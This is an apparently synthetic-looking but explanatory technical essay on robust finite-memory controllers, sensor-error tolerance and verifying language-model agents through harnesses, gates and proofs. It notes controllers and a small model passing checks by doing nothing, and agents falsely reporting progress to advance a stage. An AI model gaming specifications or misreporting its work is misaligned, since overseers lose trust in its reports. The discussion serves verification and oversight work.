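Designers rarely know exactly which world a controller will face, but they can often list the possibilities. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One of them describes the real world throughout the run, but the agent doesn't know which. A controller's robust value is its lowest value across the set.

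Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, illustrate this with an agent that must cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle. The agent can't see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and wind sometimes blows it south. If the obstacle is in the centre, the best policy is to always go right. But when the obstacle could be in any of three places, a controller optimised for one of them hits it at least once, on average, in at least one of the other two. A two-node controller optimised for all three uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is, and its collision risk is at most about 2% wherever the obstacle is.

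To check such a controller, Galesloot and colleagues merge all the worlds into one model. Building a separate induced Markov chain for each world takes too long when there are a hundred thousand worlds and the check has to run again after every change to the controller. For each action, the merged model stores each distinct effect once, however many worlds share it. In the grid, moving out of the starting cell has the same effect in every world, so it needs one entry. Acting in a cell that holds the obstacle in only one world needs two entries, one with a penalty of 100 and one without.

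Once we fix the controller, the only open question at each step is which variant applies. Suppose an opponent who sees everything picks the variants that hurt the agent most. Finding the opponent's best choices is an ordinary planning problem with full observation, which software solves quickly. The opponent may mix worlds, for example by putting the obstacle in the top row at one step and in the bottom row at the next, so the value it achieves can be lower than the robust value but never higher. There are three possible results:

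- If even this value meets the specification, a single calculation has covered every world.
- If it doesn't, and the opponent's choices all fit one world, that world is the worst case.
- Otherwise, the program splits the set of worlds and repeats the calculation on each part.

The program is PAYNT, which searches for small controllers by splitting groups of candidates in much the same way.

### Training on the worst world

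Galesloot and colleagues build this check into a search method, robust finite-memory policy gradients, or rfPG:

1. Run SAYNT briefly on a sample of worlds to estimate how many memory nodes each observation needs.
2. Start with a randomised controller of that size and arbitrary probabilities.
3. Use PAYNT to find the world in which the controller does worst.
4. Adjust the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves its value in that world.
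5. Return to step 3 until time runs out, and keep the best controller found.

An adjustment to the controller that helps in one world can hurt in another. The robust value therefore doesn't rise steadily, and the method can't guarantee that it will find the best controller of its size.

One test problem has about 12,000 possible obstacle layouts. A controller trained by ordinary gradient ascent for one layout had a value of −24 there, but −431 in the worst layout. The controller from rfPG had a worst-case value of −206. On the largest problem, which concerns the power supply of an electronic component and has more than 130,000 worlds, the best alternative method reached 64% of rfPG's robust value. The alternatives could handle only a sample of ten worlds, but that explains little of the difference, because rfPG still reached 91% when restricted to ten. On a network problem with 140 worlds,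 however, SAYNT did 7% better than rfPG by planning for a random mixture of ten of them.

Hudák and colleagues extended Lexpop, which extracts a small controller from a trained neural policy, to the same kind of problem. After each extraction, PAYNT finds the world where the controller performs worst, and the network continues training on that world along with those found earlier. The table compares average robust values after one hour. Higher is better, and the values for the drone problem are probabilities. SIG and Alergia are Lexpop's two extraction methods.

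| Problem | Worlds | States per world | rfPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, SIG | Nodes used by SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 | 2.8 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 | 2.9 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 | 3.0 |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 | 3.0 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 10.0 |
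| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 | 8.8 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 | 5.2 |

The size of each world matters more here than the number of worlds. rfPG does better than Lexpop on the two problems with the smallest worlds, although one of them has more worlds than any other problem in the table. The methods are close on avoid, where rfPG's best run was slightly better than Lexpop's. rfPG does worse on the larger problems because each adjustment requires a calculation over the full state space, whereas Lexpop's network learns from simulated runs.

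On moving_obstacles and the drone problem, that calculation was so computationally demanding that rfPG could not finish its first round, so Hudák and colleagues had to cut its controllers to one node. The very low values in those rows therefore don't measure how well the best one-node controller would do, because rfPG may not have come close to finding it.

### Robustness can take more memory

An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must also find that out and remember it. Suppose a robot takes a single reading at a junction, and the reading is correct 80% of the time. In some robots the steering is wired backwards, so the command "left" turns them right. If we know how the steering is wired, one node is enough to turn the correct way with probability 0.8. If we don't, no one-node controller can guarantee more than 0.5. But if the robot can test its steering on the way, a second node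 can store the result, and the probability returns to 0.8 in both worlds.

The experiments on avoid-large show the same effect on a larger scale. As the neural policy improved during training, the controllers extracted from it fell further behind, even though SIG could use up to ten nodes. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues kept SIG's training procedure but replaced its discrete memory with an ordinary vector of real numbers. The copy performed as well as the original network, so the memory limit, not the copying procedure, had caused the loss.

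A proof that covers more worlds is more useful, but a controller that does well in all of them may need more nodes, and every extra node enlarges the model to be checked. Sometimes it is easier to rule out some of the worlds first. For example, if someone tests the steering in the workshop and records the result, the robot needs only one node again.

The list also has to include the real environment. A worst case over 12,000 layouts with five obstacles proves nothing about a layout with six. If nobody can write down a suitable list, records of past behaviour can sometimes take its place. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) starts with a finite-state controller already in use and the data it has generated. The method combines the data with the controller's memory to estimate a fully observable model, then computes a new controller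 that departs from the old one only where there is enough data. If finite memory is enough for an optimal policy, the new controller outperforms the old one with high probability. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on failures, because both controllers could be unsafe.

### How bad can the sensors get?

Sensors drift and wear out, and a designer may not know by how much. Kraske and colleagues therefore take a finished controller and an acceptable loss of value, and calculate the largest error δ in the observation probabilities that keeps the loss within that limit. Every probability may move up or down by as much as δ, as long as the probabilities for each situation still add up to one.

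For the three-node robot at the junction, we can calculate this by hand. If each reading is wrong with probability *e*, the robot makes a wrong turn with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. This reaches the limit of 0.12 when *e* is about 0.216. The design value was 0.2, so the controller can tolerate an increase in *e* of only about 1.6 percentage points.

Larger problems have many probabilities to disturb, but the algorithm still searches over a single number, δ. A larger δ allows larger disturbances, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same. The algorithm can therefore use binary search: it tries a value of δ, checks the worst case, and halves the remaining range each time.

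The difficulty of finding the worst case depends on what the disturbance may respond to. Kraske and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- A sticky disturbance is a fixed fault. The error can depend on the state of the world and the agent's action, but it is the same every time they recur.
- A non-sticky disturbance can also depend on everything that has happened so far, as if an adversary were tampering with the readings during the run.

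A rover deciding whether to cross a patch of sand illustrates the difference. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures the grain size, moves to a different memory node for each result, and then measures the texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it measured the size correctly, a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. But if it mistook the grains for small, the same false reading keeps it out. A fixed ("sticky") fault has the same error rate in both cases, whereas a non-sticky adversary can adapt the error to the rover's memory. If the rover may lose 10% of its value, it can tolerate a sticky disturbance of 0.108 but a non-sticky one of only 0.101.

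The worst case for an adaptive disturbance can be calculated with work that grows polynomially, even though the number of possible histories is unlimited, because the controller responds to a history only through its current node. Kraske and colleagues prove that a disturbance that can depend on the node does as much damage as one that can depend on the whole history, so the worst case can be calculated separately for each pair of world state and node. For sticky disturbances, the choices are tied together across nodes, and the best known upper bound on the work is exponential. An adaptive disturbance can always reproduce a fixed fault, so a tolerance calculated for the adaptive case is safe for both.

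Their program took about 31 minutes to analyse a 47-node controller in a rock-sampling problem with 16,385 world states, but the sticky analysis ran out of memory on a version of the tiger problem with 14 world states.

The tolerances vary widely. An error of just 0.003 in the hearing probabilities can reduce the controller's value by 5% in the tiger problem, while the same loss takes an error of 0.027 in the baby problem and 0.14 in a 5 × 5 rock-sampling problem. A designer can use such numbers to choose between controllers that look equally good in the original model. Kraske and colleagues compare two controllers for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for one with about 90%. Each accepts roughly one in a hundred defective parts on the machine it was designed for, but the controller designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much larger measurement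 errors.

This analysis assumes that an observation with probability zero in the original model never occurs. It therefore covers a worn sensor that gives false readings more often, but not a broken one that sends an error code missing from the model. The controller may have no rule for that code. To cover this fault, the designer has to add the code to the model as a possible observation and specify how the controller should respond to it.

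### Memory outside the controller

A limit on memory nodes doesn't cover marks that the agent leaves in the world and reads later. A Turing machine's head, for example, is a finite-state controller, but the machine can carry out any computation because it can write such marks on an unlimited tape.

Suppose an agent with two nodes walks along a row of 20 floor tiles, each of which it can paint or wipe clean. It starts at the right end with every tile blank. In its first node, it wipes each painted tile and moves left until it reaches a blank one. It paints that tile and switches to its second node, in which it walks back to the right end and then returns to the first node. The painted tiles form a binary number that goes up by one each round, so the agent can count to more than a million with one bit of internal memory.

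The exact test for finite memory still applies to this agent, because the test treats the observations as given. But the observations now include a record of the agent's past actions, so the agent and its surroundings together can do things that two nodes alone could not.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling deliberately let an agent with a memoryless policy store information outside itself. The agent can set and clear a few external bits, which become part of its next observation. They call the approach stigmergic, after the way insects respond to traces of earlier work. One of their examples is a cart that has to travel back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but can't sense whether it is loaded. It needs only one external bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. Between the two, it drives in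 the direction the bit indicates.

There are two ways to add *L* such bits. The agent can have separate actions for changing them, which takes a step each time, or it can combine every ordinary action with every possible setting of the bits, which multiplies the number of actions by 2^*L*. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer separate actions because this keeps the learning problem smaller.

A model checker can handle external memory as long as the marks are part of the world's state. Each state of the induced Markov chain then includes the world, the marks and the memory node, and the proof is as valid as before. But moving memory out of the controller doesn't make the check smaller. If the cart has five locations and can be loaded or empty, there are at most ten world states. Adding either an external bit or a second memory node doubles the maximum number of states to check to 20.

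When the agent has more tiles to write on, the possible combinations of marks can account for most of the calculation's size. For the agent with 20 tiles, the chain has about four million reachable states, which is manageable, but with 40 tiles it would have more than four trillion. With an unlimited row of tiles, no algorithm could determine for every finite controller whether the agent ever reaches a bad state.

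Leaving the marks out keeps the model small but can make the result wrong. Suppose the agent with 20 tiles opens a hatch when it finds every tile painted, and the model treats the colour of each tile as a new coin toss each round. In the model, the hatch opens with probability 1/2²⁰ on each round, so it has about a 63% chance of opening within the first 2²⁰ rounds. In reality, it is certain to open on the last of those rounds.

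Besides painting marks, an agent can store a bit by leaving a door open or pushing a box against a wall. The designer therefore has to look for every lasting change the agent can make and later observe. A model that already tracks the positions of doors and boxes includes this memory. If the model leaves out such a change, the designer can add it or prevent the agent from making it. If people or other agents can also alter the marks, the model has to include that too.

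### Passing by doing nothing

Even with a perfect model, a controller can meet its specification and be useless. Suppose the robot at the junction may also park in the corridor. The specification P≤0.12 [F wrong] limits only the probability of a wrong turn. A controller that parks immediately meets it with a wrong-turn probability of 0, lower than the 0.104 of the best controller that turns.

The parts inspection problem has the same gap. In the model that Kraske and colleagues use, the agent loses a point for accepting a defective part, and nothing else affects its score. This is enough for their analysis, which measures how sensor errors affect false acceptances. But if someone used the score as a specification and searched for the best controller, a controller that rejected every part without inspecting it would get a perfect score. It would also pass the robustness analysis with δ = 1,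 the largest possible disturbance, because it ignores its observations.

A tight memory limit doesn't rule out a controller that passes the check by doing nothing, since such a controller needs only one node. A search that starts with the smallest controllers and stops at the first one that passes will find it before any useful controller that needs more memory.

The choice of reward can cause a similar problem during neural training. Hudák and colleagues report that in their problems with many worlds, the agent sometimes did nothing when the reward was too small and could ignore important aspects of the problem when it was too large. In most cases they also avoided penalties for failing a task, which usually made the policies too cautious. For the avoid problems, they used a reward of 400 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for running out of time.

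We can fix this by specifying what the agent should achieve as well as what it should avoid. For the robot, we can require P≥0.88 [F correct], where "correct" labels the correct turn. The three-node controller passes with a probability of 0.896, and the parked robot fails with 0. The robot could still wait for a year before turning, so we may also need a deadline or a limit on the expected number of steps.

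A policy can also satisfy a conditional requirement without ever triggering its condition. For example, the formula for the battery-powered robot required a high chance of reaching a charger whenever the battery is low. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies this, because its battery never runs low. We can detect this problem by using the model checker to compute the probability that the battery is ever low. If that probability is zero, the check hasn't tested whether the robot would reach a charger when its battery is low.

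Answering such extra questions takes little computation once the induced Markov chain exists, but the designer has to think of them. As a simple precaution, the designer can check a few deliberately useless controllers before the search begins, such as one that parks, one that rejects everything and one that always repeats the same action. The specification is incomplete if any of them passes.

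## Can language-model agents be restricted in this way?

A language-model agent can work with a few memory nodes, but only if the program around the model enforces the limit. Without that limit, the model's memory is finite but far too large to enumerate.

### Where a language model's memory is

A language model reads a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so whatever it carries over from earlier steps has to be in the context. With 100,000 possible tokens, a context of 1,000 tokens can have 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 different contents. That is about 16,600 bits of memory, compared with 1,024 bits for the recurrent network with 64 units of 16 bits, whose equations were already too large to write down.

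Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program, or harness, sends the model a context, reads an action from its reply, carries out the action and puts the result into the next context. Because the harness writes every context, it can limit the agent's memory. Suppose it sends only fixed instructions, the latest observation and the name of the current node, which is one of eight, and keeps only an action and the name of the next node from the reply. The agent is then a finite-state controller with eight nodes, and the model serves as both its action rule and its update rule. The model can still reason at length within a step, but the harness discards that reasoning when the step ends.

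Many harnesses use a state machine without limiting memory this tightly. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, one agent moves between states for generating, verifying and refining a modelling operation. These states control what the agent does next, but how much it remembers depends on how much text passes between them. *MarkovSim* also limits the context, but even a 1,000-token limit allows 10^5,000 different memories.

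### Three classes of memory

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into three classes by what the surrounding program lets them store between steps.

| Class | What the agent can store | What an algorithm can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | One of a fixed number of states | Whether the agent can reach a bad state, and with what probability |
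| A stack | Any number of unfinished tasks, with access only to the latest | Many questions about reaching a state, but not, in general, whether two agents allow the same behaviours |
| Unrestricted storage | Any amount, readable in any order | No general method for reaching a bad state; only limited runs or simplified models |

A stack suits an agent that interrupts one task to do another and then returns to the first. The agent can nest tasks to any depth, so it can have infinitely many memory states, but their regular structure still helps a checker. Suppose an agent completes a task directly with probability 0.4 and otherwise splits it into two subtasks, which it handles in the same way. The probability *x* that it ever finishes satisfies *x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*², because both subtasks have to finish. This equation is quadratic, whereas a finite controller would give linear equations. The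 solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is correct, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of adding subtasks forever.

This works when every outcome has a known probability. If the checker has to find the worst case over choices the model leaves open, some questions about stacks become undecidable, as Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2005.

Koohestani and colleagues recommend the weakest class that is sufficient for the task. Bounded memory is enough if the agent does not need to store information that can grow without limit during a run. An agent that does need to store such information needs a stack if it can manage with access to only the latest item. Otherwise, it needs unrestricted storage. An agent's class depends on how the developer configures it, so the same software framework can produce agents in different classes.

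The rule is a useful first step, but it doesn't account for memory size. An agent with a 1,000-token context and no other storage has bounded memory, so it falls in the same class as the three-node robot at the junction.

### Booking a flight in three ways

Koohestani and colleagues apply the rule to an example in which a user asks an agent to book a flight to London for under $500. The agent can search for flights, check a calendar and make a booking.

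- With bounded memory, the program has a slot for each detail it needs, such as destination, date and budget, and each slot has finitely many possible values. The agent asks for missing details, gets the user's confirmation and books.
- With a stack, the agent can put the trip aside to check the calendar, return to the trip, and then do the same for the flight search. Each of these subtasks can have subtasks of its own.
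- With unrestricted storage, the agent can search repeatedly, keep notes and files, and reread any of them later.

A booking like this one doesn't require open-ended research, so one of the first two designs is enough. With the first, a model checker can calculate the probability that the agent books without the user's confirmation.

Even the simplest design can have many nodes. With 50 destinations, 365 dates and 20 budget levels, plus a "not yet known" value for each, it has 51 × 366 × 21 = 391,986 combinations. Recording whether the user has confirmed doubles that to about 784,000, which takes 20 bits to store. A checker can often merge most of these nodes. For example, if it tracks only whether each of the three slots is full and whether the user has confirmed, 2⁴ = 16 states remain.

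The merged model is reliable only if the merging loses nothing that matters. Koohestani and colleagues require an exact abstraction: if two situations share a merged state, every observation must allow the same actions in both, and those actions must lead to the same merged states. The 16 states meet this requirement if the program treats all destinations, dates and budgets alike. If the program skips the confirmation for budgets below $100, the states no longer meet it, because two situations with the same slots filled can allow different actions.

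This condition compares only which moves are possible. For the probabilities to be right as well, the agent must make a given move with the same probability in every situation that shares a state. A language model might instead try to book too early in 1% of conversations about London and 5% of those about Paris. The condition also assumes that nothing outside the declared memory influences the model. If the developer leaves the old conversation in the context, details that the 16 states omit can affect the model's moves.

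A checker doesn't need the model's probabilities if it lets an imaginary opponent choose among the permitted moves, as in the robustness checks over many worlds. If the program carries out a booking only in a state where the user has confirmed, the opponent can never cause an unconfirmed booking, whatever the model writes. But the opponent can also keep asking for the destination forever, so this method can't show that the agent will ever book a flight.

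### Several agents with one set of notes

A group of agents with bounded memory still has bounded memory. Three agents with ten nodes each have at most 1,000 combinations of nodes, apart from whatever the program needs to decide whose turn it is. But Koohestani and colleagues point out that if the agents share a store that can grow without limit and that they can read and rewrite freely, the group can simulate a Turing machine, as a single agent can when it has an unlimited row of tiles to paint. Someone who checked each agent separately would not find this out.

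A quota on the store makes the system finite again, but even one kilobyte of shared notes can have 2^8,192 different contents, which is too many for a model checker to enumerate. To make enumeration possible, the designer has to restrict what the agents can write, for example to a few fields with a few possible values each.

### Checking memoryless language models

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied model checking to language models with no memory between steps. The agent sees the full state of the world, so it doesn't need to remember anything. Their tool works as follows:

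1. It describes the current state in a prompt, together with the rules and the goal.
2. It reads an action from the model's reply. If the reply contains no valid action, it can use a default one.
3. It does the same for every state that the chosen actions can lead to, which gives the induced Markov chain, and Storm then checks the chain.

In the taxi task, the agent has to reach a petrol station before the fuel runs out. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes, and about two-thirds of its moves send it sideways instead. In the stock market task, it tries to increase its capital without losing all its money and shares. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models, the largest with seven billion parameters, against policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of each bad outcome:

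| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained baseline | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, an agent that picks every direction at random falls into a hole with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did barely better than chance. Mistral's perfect score is another case of an agent passing without doing anything useful. Its Markov chain has only four states and ten transitions, which matches a policy of always trying to move up from the top row. The edge of the grid blocks that move, so the agent stays where it is or slips left or right, giving two transitions for each of the two end cells and three for each of the two middle cells. The agent therefore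 never falls into a hole, but it never reaches the goal either.

These models were small even in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The procedure works with any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed. A developer could also store the replies in a table and deploy the table, so that the agent in use is exactly the one that passed verification. The procedure could handle several memory nodes if the prompt included the current node and the reply included the next one. Gross and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how well a language model would use a small memory.

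Running the language model takes most of the time. Llama's stock market chain had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about one second per state. At that speed, the 1.56 million pairs in Lexpop's drone problem would take about 18 days unless many copies of the model ran in parallel. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

### Does a state machine make the agent worse?

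When a task's rules are clear, a state machine can make a language-model agent much more reliable. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this on simulated office projects. Over 44 turns, a user asks the agent to carry out a project's steps out of order and changes the plan partway through. The agent must do each step once, after its prerequisites, and skip cancelled steps. In one trap, the user mentions a finished step again with a new order number but doesn't ask for it to be redone. A run succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes.

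A state machine records which steps are open, blocked, done or cancelled. It marks a step as done only when it has a receipt. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent this information in three ways and compared them with the conversation alone. The checklist shows the state of every step, the instruction says what the state implies for the current request, and the gate also refuses any action that breaks the rules. The table gives the share of successful runs for projects with ten steps:

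| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

All four versions keep the conversation in the context, so none limits the model's memory. But the model hardly needs that memory. Zhang and colleagues report that a memoryless policy of booking whatever the user requests would succeed 99% of the time behind the gate, and every time if the state machine contained no errors. The state machine therefore holds nearly everything the agent has to remember. If the change of plan is known in advance, recording which of ten steps are done and whether the change has happened takes at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states, or 11 bits.

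An agent that keeps the wrong memories can fail almost every time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the conversation with the original plan, the last two exchanges and some retrieved passages, the agent succeeded in at most 2% of runs. It usually failed because it skipped necessary steps.

The gate's advantage shrinks as models improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 runs with only the conversation, provided the plan stated that each step should happen once. For a model like that, the gate's main benefit is that someone can check it.

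A gate also enforces the program's mistakes. When another model reworded the user's requests, the program sometimes matched a request to the wrong step, and success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when something is due, a gate that enforced the program's judgement lowered the smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. But on an airline customer-service benchmark, a gate built from the airline's policy raised the larger model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. It made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy.

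Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared fixed workflows with free agents. A fixed workflow is an ordinary program that calls a language model for particular subtasks and shows it only the relevant part of the context. A free agent has the same tools but chooses each step itself. Over 19 tasks, the fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, but the results varied a great deal. Here are six of the tasks, all with the same model:

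| Task | Fixed, score | Free, score | Fixed, dollars per 100 cases | Free, dollars per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date understanding | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 2.40 |
| Penguins in a table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Sports understanding | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| FinQA (financial questions) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| MedAgentBench (medical tasks) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

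The free agent scored higher on the first four tasks, by 0.01 to 0.09, and much lower on the last two. On geometric shapes and penguins, a single call to the model without tools beat both. The researchers designed and tuned the fixed workflows by hand for each task, which may account for some of their success. A developer who can't work out the right steps in advance won't get the same benefit.

An agent that reports its own progress can make a permitted move to the next stage without having completed the last. *StateGate* (2026) criticises harnesses that allow this, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by requiring receipts. A model checker can't detect the problem unless its model includes the possibility of false reports.

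### Learning rules as automata

CEDAR (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) turns instructions in ordinary language into finite automata, which then control an agent in the game Minecraft. Its learning method is descended from L*, the algorithm behind CPLUS, but the teacher is a language model instead of a planner. CEDAR queries the model on whether particular sequences of events comply with an instruction. Both systems use failed runs to correct the automaton, but CEDAR gets them by trying the automaton out in the game instead of from a model checker, as CPLUS does.

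CEDAR learns separate automata for skills and rules and then combines them. The automaton for mining diamonds has seven states and the one for sleeping at night has nine. Together they could have 63 combined states, but only 17 are reachable. The combined automaton accepts a sequence of events only if both of its parts do, so the sleeping rule applies throughout the task.

Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes programs freely. The agents were told to craft a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds and sleep at night. Some versions of Voyager and CodeAct also had an assertion, a test meant to make the agent sleep once night had fallen.

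| Agent | Found a diamond | Followed the rule | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Voyager with assertions | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct with assertions | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CEDAR | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The assertions failed because the program tested them only between pieces of generated code, so an agent still running a long piece at nightfall kept working. With five runs per agent, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's success rate extends down to 48%, and the other agents' intervals extend up to 52%. Part of CEDAR's advantage may also come from testing the rule at every event, which a programmer could do without learning an automaton.

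CEDAR's performance on ordinary crafting tasks depends on whether it has skills to reuse. With a library of saved skills, it made a diamond pickaxe in 23 of 25 runs, compared with 17 for Voyager. Without a library, it made a compass in nine runs, compared with 17 for Voyager. While learning to get its first diamond, CEDAR made more queries to the language model than Voyager at first (18 compared with four by the time it collected logs), but fewer in total (37 compared with 75).

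The guarantee applies to the automata CEDAR learned, which may not match what the user meant. If an automaton has no symbol for an event that matters, it can omit part of the instruction without any visible failure. Chen and colleagues say their learned rules are not certified safety specifications. The agent's memory is also slightly larger than the automaton, because the agent temporarily remembers moves that have just failed.

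Chen and colleagues expect finite automata to be enough when a task has finitely many milestones, such as "has three cobblestones", and each subtask ends within a bounded number of events. Minecraft's inventory tracks the number of cobblestones, so the automaton only has to react when the count reaches three. A task that requires unlimited counting or arbitrary data structures needs a more powerful controller.

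### What longer tasks would lose

Office projects and Minecraft rules have a structure that a designer can write down or a program can learn, but much of the value of language-model agents comes from longer and less predictable work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

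In a task of that length, an agent may read hundreds of files, try several approaches and remember why each one failed. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each of 200 files requires a controller with 2^200 nodes. Keeping the facts in a file moves that memory out of the controller, but the check still has to cover it. No published experiment seems to measure how much the time horizon falls when an agent can carry only a few bits from one step to the next.

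A 50% horizon also implies much lower reliability than a strict check requires. If failures occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

Small automata can reproduce some of the behaviour of unrestricted agents, but this is weak evidence that such agents need little memory. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs finite automata from the logs of agents that write software, browse the web or serve customers. For 12 collections of logs, automata with 7 to 43 states could reproduce at least 99.7% of new runs. They reproduce only the kinds of action, such as "search", "edit" and "submit", not what the agent searched for or changed. Each automaton has exactly one more state than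 there are kinds of action, so the state does little more than record the latest action.

Automata like these describe an agent without restricting it. Successful and failed runs fit them equally well, so a run's fit doesn't indicate whether it succeeded. The automata can still help with monitoring. In one collection of software tasks, 95% of successful runs reached the "submit" state, compared with 56% of failed ones.

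### Proving that one program is safe

Instead of restricting the agent's memory, developers can prove that a particular program meets its specification. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, since they need a proof for only one program. A developer or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. This checking is routine even though the proof may be difficult to find, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

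Suppose the booking agent may keep unlimited notes. The surrounding program stores the flight and fare the user most recently approved, and only the user can set this entry. The program makes a booking only if the flight and fare match the entry and the fare is below $500. After booking, it deletes the entry. At the start of a run, no booking exists. Each later step either makes no booking or makes one that passed the test. By induction, no run of any length contains an unapproved booking.

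Because this proof treats the language model's output as arbitrary text, it covers all 10^5,000 contexts and any amount of notes without listing them, and the developer doesn't have to reduce the agent's memory. It relies on an inductive invariant, as did the proof that a recurrent network would keep a pole balanced. When a few lines of code can enforce a rule, limiting the agent to a small number of nodes doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

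The proof doesn't show that the agent will find a good flight, or any flight. That depends on what the language model writes, which nobody knows how to derive from its billions of weights. With a small controller and a model of how users and airlines respond, a checker can calculate the probability of a successful booking as well as rule out a bad one. The checker also produces a counterexample when the controller fails, whereas a developer who can't find a proof doesn't know whether the program is unsafe or is safe for a reason they have missed.

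Proofs about whole programs used to take a lot of work. The 2009 proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, so that figure is a poor guide to the effort needed today. Someone still has to write the specification and describe how the outside world behaves, just as for a finite controller.

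Researchers have begun to apply such methods to programs that language models write. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2024 that converts generated robot programs into automata and checks them against safety rules. *StateGate* describes a compiler that turns an agent's behaviour into verified modules, so that the agent doesn't have to call a language model at every step. The paper also argues that a fixed workflow conflicts with the purpose of an agent meant to discover things for itself.

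Koohestani and colleagues suggest a mixed design, in which a controller with finite memory or a stack decides which tools the agent can use, and more powerful components work behind it. In the booking example, the language model could then search and keep notes without limit, while a small controller handled confirmation and payment. A model checker could cover every state of that controller, provided no payment could bypass it.
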